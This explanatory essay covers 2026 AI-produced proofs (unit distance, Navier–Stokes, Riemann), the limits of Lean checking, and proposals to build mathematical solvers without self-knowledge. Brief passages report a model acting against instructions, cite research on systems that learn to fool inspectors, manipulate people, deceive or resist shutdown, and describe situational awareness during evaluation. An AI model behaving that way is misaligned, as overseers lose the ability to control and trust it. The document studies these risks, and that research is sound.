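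The Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, explain why 65 works so well. In this system 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, the two ways of writing 65. Each further prime of this type doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger (17, 29, 37), so the distance grows quickly and the grid has to grow with it. The total comes to about

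$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant C. Since log log n tends to infinity, the gain in the exponent dies away. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's proof constructs arrangements of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ = 0.014 works. The factor n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but any fixed positive δ is enough to refute the conjecture.

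The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number fields. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding the root of a polynomial to the fractions, and its degree d measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree d, one small prime can split into d factors, which form d/2 pairs, so there are 2^(d/2) ways to take one factor from each pair. The number of choices now grows with d while the primes stay the same. Some choices don't correspond to a number in the field, but enough of them do if the proof uses enough primes.

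Suppose this gives each point bᵈ neighbours at distance 1, where b > 1, and the arrangement has n = cᵈ points. Then

$$b^d = n^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\log b}{\log c},$$

so the total is about n^(1+δ). Because δ doesn't depend on d, the gain no longer dies away.

This works only if c stays bounded as d grows, and in many sequences of fields it does not, because their whole numbers become too thinly spread. The proof therefore uses an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger fields in which the spread stays bounded. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that number theorists already knew how to build such towers, and that the surprise was their connection to distances in the plane.

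OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems as part of an evaluation. It says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model "rather than from a system trained specifically for mathematics", and that nobody had built a search procedure around the model or aimed it at this problem. This description rules out a system like AlphaProof, but OpenAI did not say how much mathematics the model had seen or how many mathematical problems it had trained on. Outside mathematicians checked the original proof, and Alon and colleagues wrote a shorter, human-verified version. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and paused internal use after it acted against instructions.

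### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\nabla^2 u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (friction), and f an outside force. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Institute's formulation has four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. In statements A and B, the fluid never reaches infinite speed when there is no outside force. In C and D, it can do so under a smooth outside force.

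OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem description, which say that smooth solutions can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and the force creates a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. Some terms in the equations become enormous near the centre, but they cancel, so the force stays smooth. The result does not show whether solutions can break down without a force. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

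OpenAI used a model still in training, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. Groups of agents could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that it cost several million dollars (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

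People steered the work throughout. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and assigned the four statements to different groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to share each group's best ideas with the others. The agents' solution also draws heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular solutions by adding infinitely many smooth layers. The main gap left in their method was keeping the combined force smooth.

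### What Lean settled about the Navier–Stokes proof

After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra wrote a Lean version in 17 hours. As with any Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one, in this case the problem Clay posed. But OpenAI also published a paper, and readers naturally took the Lean code as a check of the paper's argument.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the user's original argument was correct. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the proof.

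They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper controls a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorems need five. The Lean theorems are therefore weaker and don't support any step of the paper that needs the four-derivative version. For a pressure estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

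Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026) that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs. There is therefore much stronger evidence for the result than for the paper's correctness. Mathematicians who want to learn from the solution have to check the paper in the usual way or read the code. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so it gives little guidance on whether a careful team could translate a particular paper faithfully.

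### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Understanding AI instead reports 706 "significant results" without explaining the number, which may come from a later count or a different way of counting. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, and that number is a better guide to how much mathematics the release contains, since one family can include several proofs of the same result.

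OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. These numbers don't give a success rate, because a family can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. An average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive kind of answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof.

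One exception was a result about the Riemann zeta function, discussed below, whose write-up people edited for readability. Mathematicians already knew that a region next to the line with real part 1 contains no zeros, but the known region narrows further up the plane. The manuscript contains a claimed proof that there are no zeros with real part above 7/8. Other manuscripts contain claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and of part of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

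The release was checked much less than the other three results. Lean proofs cover about 42% of the main results, and the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

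On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It published both. It also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists is withholding that 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct, so outsiders cannot assess it.

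### The Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

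On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They also claimed to have proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, but not for the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalised" hypothesis. News reports do not specify the version of Claude.

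Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem about curves. The method limits the number of points in a set by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times at each of them. For example, if a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes ten times at every point of a set, the set has at most ten points. Vanishing ten times has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so the proof uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts as a substitute.

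Reports differ on who found the substitute. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Alpöge's note credits Claude with the idea of the chain. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain must be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

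Alpöge chose not to publish the paper he drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code in 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, for four reasons:

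- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result.
- Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. The checks ran on an exported copy that contains only the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have affected them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in the others.

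By the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, Lean's checker had accepted each file individually, but its runs over the complete exported proof had not finished. No check had rejected anything. The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved that day, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

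This verification is stronger than the one for Navier–Stokes in one respect, because the statement came from Mathlib and Alpöge published no paper, so nobody had to trust a new translation of the problem or match the code to a written argument. But no person can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival 900-page draft, written without AI, might be easier to learn from if it is correct, but mathematicians are still working through it.

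### Breadth of knowledge

These results help explain why general-purpose models now lead specialized provers. The unit distance proof needed facts that algebraic number theorists knew and most geometers had no reason to learn. Maier's summary of the Riemann proof lists ingredients from across number theory. A model trained on papers from many fields can try such combinations, while AlphaProof had to build its proofs from Lean tactics and the results in Mathlib.

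Besides breadth, the model's advantage in some cases may have been that it could keep working on a promising recent idea for far longer than its human competitors. The Navier–Stokes solution followed a strategy that two specialists in the field had already developed, and it used an enormous amount of computation. A similar issue arose in August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from its Astra model. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper credit.

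A system can also gain some of its breadth after training. The Navier–Stokes agents could read stored web pages, and agents in an Anthropic project on the zeta function downloaded 54 papers to check whether their result was new. A solver with a good mathematical library could therefore make up for some gaps in its training, though it would still need to choose the right searches.

These proofs drew on mathematical knowledge, such as class field towers and theta lifts, that has nothing to do with AI systems. The argument for giving provers broad knowledge is therefore not in itself an argument for giving them knowledge of their own identity.

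### Planning work that lasts for days

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the best-documented long run, the zeta function project. In August an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After the employee told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself (subagents). It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

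Two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 gave them suggestions, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The subagents ran 2,400 commands in total, and the project used 31 million tokens. Some refereed the others' work, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so.

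Coordinating this work requires some form of self-model for planning. The coordinator has to decide what to delegate, what to include in each subagent's instructions, and when a line of work has failed. It also helps to know that a new copy starts without the coordinator's memory of the conversation. But a person managing 60 temporary assistants would need almost the same information. The coordinator could treat the subagents as capable colleagues with no memory of the project, without representing them as copies of itself.

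If 13 copies of one model approve a proof, they may all have missed the same mistake, as Nemotron's graders did at the 2026 Olympiad. A coordinator that took into account that its referees were copies would put less weight on their agreement and ask for an outside check. Claude did ask for one, but it may have been following the ordinary practice of having experts review mathematics. Anthropic does not report why Claude asked.

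The project also gives the clearest sign that a model's beliefs about AI can affect its mathematics, in this case seemingly for the worse. Claude doubted at first that it could make progress, which Anthropic suggests may be because its training had taught it that open problems are hard and that AI models have limitations. The employee's later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going", and Anthropic thinks they helped. The prompt for Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, included similar encouragement.

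OpenAI seems to have dealt with the same problem in October. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a line telling the model that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". AlphaProof Nexus's prompt about George Dantzig had the same purpose. These examples don't show how much the encouragement helped. In the zeta project, the second session also had subagents and far more time, which could explain the improvement without any change in Claude's confidence. A fair test would repeat the run many times with and without the encouragement, using equal computation. If Claude's doubts came from text about the weaknesses of earlier models, that text gave it an outdated estimate of its own ability, and a model that hadn't seen the text might have needed less persuading.

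Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August had even less human input. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement during the 11 days, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Claude agents wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems and the final proof used 29,500 of them. About 3% went unused, so the agents kept to a coherent plan, though the count leaves out failed attempts and the agents could follow a known proof.

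Lean probably made the coordination easier. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, any agent can use it without knowing anything about the agent that proved it. An agent that joins on the ninth day can read the list of proven and unproven statements and start work. The files thus hold much of the information that a planning self-model would otherwise have to supply. The Riemann project may have worked the same way, but this is a guess, because Alpöge's published note is mostly about the mathematics.

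In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the model had less need to plan the whole project because staff decided which problems deserved more agents and arranged the exchange of ideas. In the October release, a single agent with a single prompt was usually enough. Those agents still had to decide what to try next over several hours, but OpenAI has not said whether they could see how much time or computation they had left. Neither OpenAI's announcements of the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results nor Anthropic's account of the zeta project reports any test of what the models know about themselves.

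## Removing text about AI from training, and designs for solvers ignorant of themselves

The models that solved famous open problems in 2026 almost certainly learned a great deal about AI along with mathematics, because their developers train them on broad text. Several researchers have proposed deliberately building systems that lack such knowledge. They disagree about whether to leave out knowledge of people, a concept of "me", or lasting goals. Experiments have so far tested the simpler question of whether a small language model gets worse when its developers remove text about AI from its training or use only text that predates computers.

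### Systems that know little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that safety researchers should put more effort into systems without human models, by which they mean learned representations of how people think or of what they would approve of. One of their main worries is about checking. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and human inspectors pass every good design and 5% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

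$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95.$$

A system that has learned what inspectors like may produce bad designs that look good. In a hypothetical case where inspectors pass half of its bad designs, the chance that an approved design is good falls to about 0.67. Human approval is therefore weaker evidence when the system has learned to predict it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They add that a good psychological model of people would make it much easier for a system to manipulate them or hide its activity.

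Mathematics suits this proposal well, and Kumar and Garrabrant name theorem proving as an example of a complex task that doesn't depend on people. Lean's kernel supplies the independent check they want. They also think an AI trained in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGeometry is close to what they describe.

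They are less sure what such a system could be used for. People would have to turn useful tasks into problems with exact specifications, and access to a superhuman theorem prover doesn't obviously lead to a good future. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. People may also want to supervise how a system thinks, and a system trained to satisfy its supervisors will learn about them.

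Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, STEM AI, is more specific. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't thinking about anything else. He mainly wants to avoid a model that understands people well enough to trick them. He doesn't expect the restriction to make the model's goals safe, and he notes that a model which thinks only about these problems could still create models that think about other things.

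Both proposals are meant to keep a system from learning about people, which would also prevent most self-knowledge. A system that knows nothing about people can't know that developers made it or that testers are watching it, so it would lack situational awareness. It could still have self-assessment and a planning self-model, because judging a proof or dividing up eight hours of work requires no facts about people.

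### A predictor with no concept of "me"

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a system that can learn about everything, including AI, as long as its picture of the world gives no special place to itself. Byrnes imagines such a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that an AI project uses that computer, but it won't conclude that the project is "me", because it has no such concept. Unlike a filter on training data, this design keeps the facts about AI systems but leaves out the link between those facts and the system itself.

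The system would only predict text or other data, so users would have to phrase their questions as requests for predictions. To find a cure for cancer, Byrnes would ask for the most probable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. For mathematics, a user could ask for the most probable text of a paper that proves a given theorem. The predicted paper might be wrong, but Lean could check it. Byrnes argues that a system that doesn't know it exists would have no reason to protect itself, deceive anyone or gather resources.

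If the system is used repeatedly, it may have to predict its own behaviour. Once newspapers report that the oracle in Mexico has cured cancer, its next prediction may include the oracle, whose behaviour it would have to predict from public information. To avoid this, Byrnes suggests asking for a cure found by people with no access to an AI oracle.

Byrnes also thinks his proposal is incompatible with reinforcement learning, which most strong provers use. His example of a self-aware system is a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, because its models contain a special concept of its own actions. On a strict reading, AlphaProof is self-aware too, since its search represents the tactics it could apply next, but it probably has no concept of being an AI. His definition therefore covers some planning self-models that look harmless. He also warns that a self-unaware system will immediately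 start to model itself if anyone tries to turn it into an agent.

Some readers doubted that anyone could build it. One commenter replied that knowing "you are a thing that affects the world" often helps in predicting the world, and expected two of Byrnes's three example designs to develop self-models. Byrnes conceded that his remaining example, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, was not obviously self-unaware either. He replaced the post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later noted there that he was no longer personally excited about the direction.

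In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to have no built-in situational awareness or lasting goals, because they fear agents that deceive people or resist being switched off to reach a goal. It would still assess its own answers by stating how uncertain it is about each one. This design suits mathematics reasonably well, since evidence from the Olympiad systems suggests that judging one's own proofs is the most useful kind of self-knowledge.

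Nobody has built any of these systems at a large enough scale to test them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research on what causes situational awareness, and on whether developers can prevent it, is still in its early stages.

### Filtering out discussion of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the experiment closest to these proposals, although they were testing something different: whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems teaches a model to misbehave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

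For one model, Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI. The filter removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a safety organisation, a fictional AI such as HAL 9000, or a general term such as "LLM". It also removed documents that mentioned an intelligent entity, such as a robot, along with a hostile word such as "kills" or "deceives". In total it removed 9.30% of the first body of text and 7.88% of the second. They then repeated documents that had passed the filter to keep the totals the same.

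They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model did so 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. After the same further training to act as assistants, the two models scored as follows on tests of general ability.

| Test | What it measures | Unfiltered | Filtered |
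|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics in words | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | recall of facts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | spelling and characters | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The mathematics score didn't change, which is reassuring because the filter was crude and removed a lot of technical writing. Its most common triggers included "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". A control model trained without the same amount of unrelated technical text would mainly help explain a drop in the score, but the score didn't drop.

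The test could still have missed a small effect. If Tice and colleagues used all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, chance could hide a difference of three or four percentage points. Differences between training runs may be even larger, since three other models in the study, trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI, scored 0.30, 0.36 and 0.37. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random starting points.

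The filtered model still knew about AI, which is a bigger limitation. Tice and colleagues designed the filter to preserve basic knowledge of AI, so a neutral sentence about it could stay. They tuned the list to catch all 230 troubling documents in a hand-labelled sample, but this doesn't show how much it missed in hundreds of billions of tokens. If 5% of the text were about AI and the filter missed 1% of it, 250 million tokens would remain, or roughly 2,000 books. Their scenarios also put the model in the role of an AI assistant, which gave it information about its identity that a test of ignorance would have to withhold.

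In their experiments, adding stories about AI systems that behave well lowered misaligned choices to 9%, much further than filtering did. A chatbot developer may therefore get a safer model by adding good examples of AI behaviour than by removing text about AI. This finding matters less for a solver that only ever receives theorems.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, but filtered out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Their list of terms cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents without further review. They tried removing all the rest, and they tried letting a small classifier decide, which took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, and did no worse on unrelated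 subjects.

They could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, however. A solver with filtered training would have the same weakness if it could search the web. Identity knowledge should also be much easier to restore than biology, because one sentence can tell a solver that it is a language model, while making a pathogen requires many facts that depend on one another.

### Models that have read nothing later than 1930

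Training only on text written before computers existed is a cleaner way to remove AI, because a cutoff date is much easier to apply than a list of forbidden topics. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

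The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge. When the researchers dropped questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the overall gap roughly halved. The two did about equally well on numeracy. This result is stronger than the one from filtering in that talkie's training text had nothing about language models or computers, apart from leaks, but weaker in that the tasks are much simpler than writing a proof.

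A solver may lose much of its programming ability along with the text about AI. Levine and colleagues gave models a standard test of short Python programs, with a few examples in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained only on pre-1931 text did far worse than modern ones, and each of their correct programs was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters forward and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

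Something similar would happen with Lean, which is absent from a 1930 model's training text. The model would also lack most of the mathematics behind the 2026 proofs. The infinite class field towers in the unit distance proof, for example, date from 1964. If such a model failed at research mathematics, its ignorance of AI would be one of the least likely explanations.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. It scored 43.3% on ARC-Easy and 27.9% on the harder version of the same science test, where guessing gives about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters, scored 77.4% and 51.6%. Talkie scored 55.8% and 35.6%, and a model with a cutoff of 1900 scored lower than TypewriterLM. Among the three models trained on historical text,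 those with later cutoffs scored higher, but they were also bigger and trained on more text.

Poor transcription explains part of the gap. Nearly all text from before 1931 reaches these models through software that reads scanned pages and makes many errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on the raw output was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

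The cutoff is not perfect either. An earlier version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the current one learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when old books have modern introductions or libraries record the wrong dates. If facts as prominent as these get through a careful filter, some text about computers may too.

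Even if no later text leaks into its training data, a 1930 model also has some idea of thinking machines. Ada Lovelace discussed in 1843 what Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could and could not do, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* brought the word "robot" into English in the 1920s. But nearly every "I" in its training text refers to a person, so a base model of this kind would presumably describe itself as a person. It would then have a false belief about its identity rather than none. For a chatbot, this might be worse than knowing the truth, since a system that believes it is human could act on human ambitions. AlphaGeometry's transformer avoids the problem because its vocabulary has no words for describing itself.

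Models with a series of cutoff dates could help separate these effects. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists one English family with a new model for every year from 1999 to 2024. Writing about language models grew enormously over that period, so researchers could give each model the same questions about itself and the same arithmetic, and see whether both scores rise together. Later models also know more about everything else, so a rise in both scores would prove little, but a rise in only one would be more informative.

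### How modern traits come back in post-training

Even a perfectly filtered base model needs further training before it can hold a conversation, and the data for this usually comes from modern assistants. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid modern data by taking their first questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five, and its manner became more modern. After this training, a smaller version wrote in the style of internet list articles.

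Talkie's developers don't report asking it what it is, before or after this stage. A judge that can pass on a preference for lists could also pass on the idea that helpful replies come from an AI assistant, so the model's knowledge of what it is may well have returned. The same is probably true of the filtered model of Tice and colleagues, which trained on the same 2.15 million modern conversations as the unfiltered model. Their main results don't include a test of whether the model knows what it is.

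Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Each answer used to train TypewriterLM as an assistant may contain only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program rejects any answer that breaks the rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge. TypewriterLM learned to write the questions for nearly 288,000 more. The rule makes it hard for modern ideas to enter, though an answer could still mention "a machine that answers letters" if the passage contained the right words.

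A mathematical specialist can avoid most of this trouble. It doesn't need to be trained on conversations, and if Lean supplies the reward, no modern assistant has to judge its work. The natural design would therefore be to train a base model on filtered text, then apply reinforcement learning on Lean proofs. Nobody seems to have tried this, although Tice and colleagues have released a matching pair of models, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 is only slightly larger than these, so a model of this size can reach an interesting level of mathematical ability after enough training. Researchers could give both of Tice and colleagues' models the same Lean training and compare the results.

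### Whether strong reasoning produces a self-model

All of these designs might fail if a strong enough reasoner could work out what was left out. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, gives an example from tests by Laine and colleagues. When asked to describe its situation, Claude 3 Opus answered that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, though nobody had told it so. A commenter on Byrnes's post described a similar problem at an advertising company where they had worked. The company had removed personal details from its customer data to meet European legal standards, but the staff later found that they could still narrow each record down to about three people by combining details that seemed harmless separately.

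One reply is that Claude 3 Opus had relevant information and was asked about its situation, while a prover that receives only proof states has no such information and gets no such question. Claude's training data included text about language models and studies of them, and Anthropic had trained it to present itself as an AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes knowing how people evaluate language models in general from using that knowledge when one is being evaluated oneself. Claude already had the general knowledge, and it applied that knowledge to itself after somebody asked.

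Training also has to give the model some reason to look. Let s be what the solver can see, a the best next step, and z a fact about the solver. Learning to represent z earns a lower loss or a higher reward only if it helps to predict a once s is known, or in the notation of information theory,

$$I(a; z \mid s) > 0.$$

The best tactic for a Lean goal doesn't depend on who chooses it, so it doesn't help a solver to know that it is a language model. Knowing that it has three steps left can help a good deal, because a solver near its limit should try a quick automatic tactic instead of starting a long induction. When the proof is in ordinary language, it also helps to know that a hidden grader will read it. By this reasoning, training on hard mathematics should encourage a solver to model itself for planning and to be somewhat aware of graders, but not to know what kind of system it is.

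The same condition explains why the commenter's objection to Byrnes is weaker in mathematics. A predictor benefits from knowing that it affects the world when its outputs change what it will have to predict later. Publishing a cure changes later news, but attempting a theorem doesn't change whether the theorem is true. The main exception is a long project, where a solver reads its own files back as input, and even then it can treat them as an earlier worker's notes.

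This reply has two gaps. First, the formula describes what training rewards, but networks also learn things as by-products of learning something useful. A solver that has learned to exploit the habits of problem-setters, for example, has the beginnings of a model of people, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned. Second, general models that reason at length in ordinary language can combine facts as they work, whether or not training ever rewarded the conclusion, so what they can work out about themselves depends almost entirely on which facts they have.

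Another argument is that a system can't manage a project lasting days without representing its own abilities and limits. This seems right, and it is consistent with Byrnes's warning about self-unaware agents. But a record of past attempts, a step counter and an estimate of which lemmas are too hard would cover most of what such a project needs, and ordinary code supplies much of this in AlphaProof and Seed-Prover. None of this information describes what kind of thing is doing the work, so the argument supports the need for a self-model for planning but gives little reason to think the system must represent its identity.

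The filtering and historical experiments are consistent with the reply, since the models could still do arithmetic although their training data lacked most or nearly all text about AI. But the experiments can't test the argument from inference, because neither model is a strong reasoner. The filtered model got about a third of the questions right on a school mathematics test. The experiments can't test the argument from long work either. Tice and colleagues say their models are incapable of the long reasoning and tool use that realistic tests would need, and they did no reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It therefore remains open whether such ignorance would make a model worse at a week-long research problem.

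AlphaProof is better evidence for the reply, although nobody has tested what its network knows.

Researchers could test the argument from inference by telling talkie, in words from 1930, that it answers letters within seconds, never sleeps, knows thousands of newspapers by heart and has no memory of eating. They could then ask what it probably is, and repeat the test with models of several sizes. If larger models were more likely to conclude that they were machines, that would suggest filtering only works until models are capable enough to infer what they are. Levine and colleagues hope to train much bigger models and estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model might be capable enough to make the test worthwhile, but it would be far less capable than the models that now solve open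 problems.

### What the Riemann proof signals

When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an old disagreement about mathematics and dangerous AI became urgent. According to Understanding AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", meaning that people had named it in advance as a warning sign. He compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium at 15% is well short of weapons grade, but nearly nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to that level is done. Presumably he meant that the proof is not itself a catastrophe but brings us close to one.

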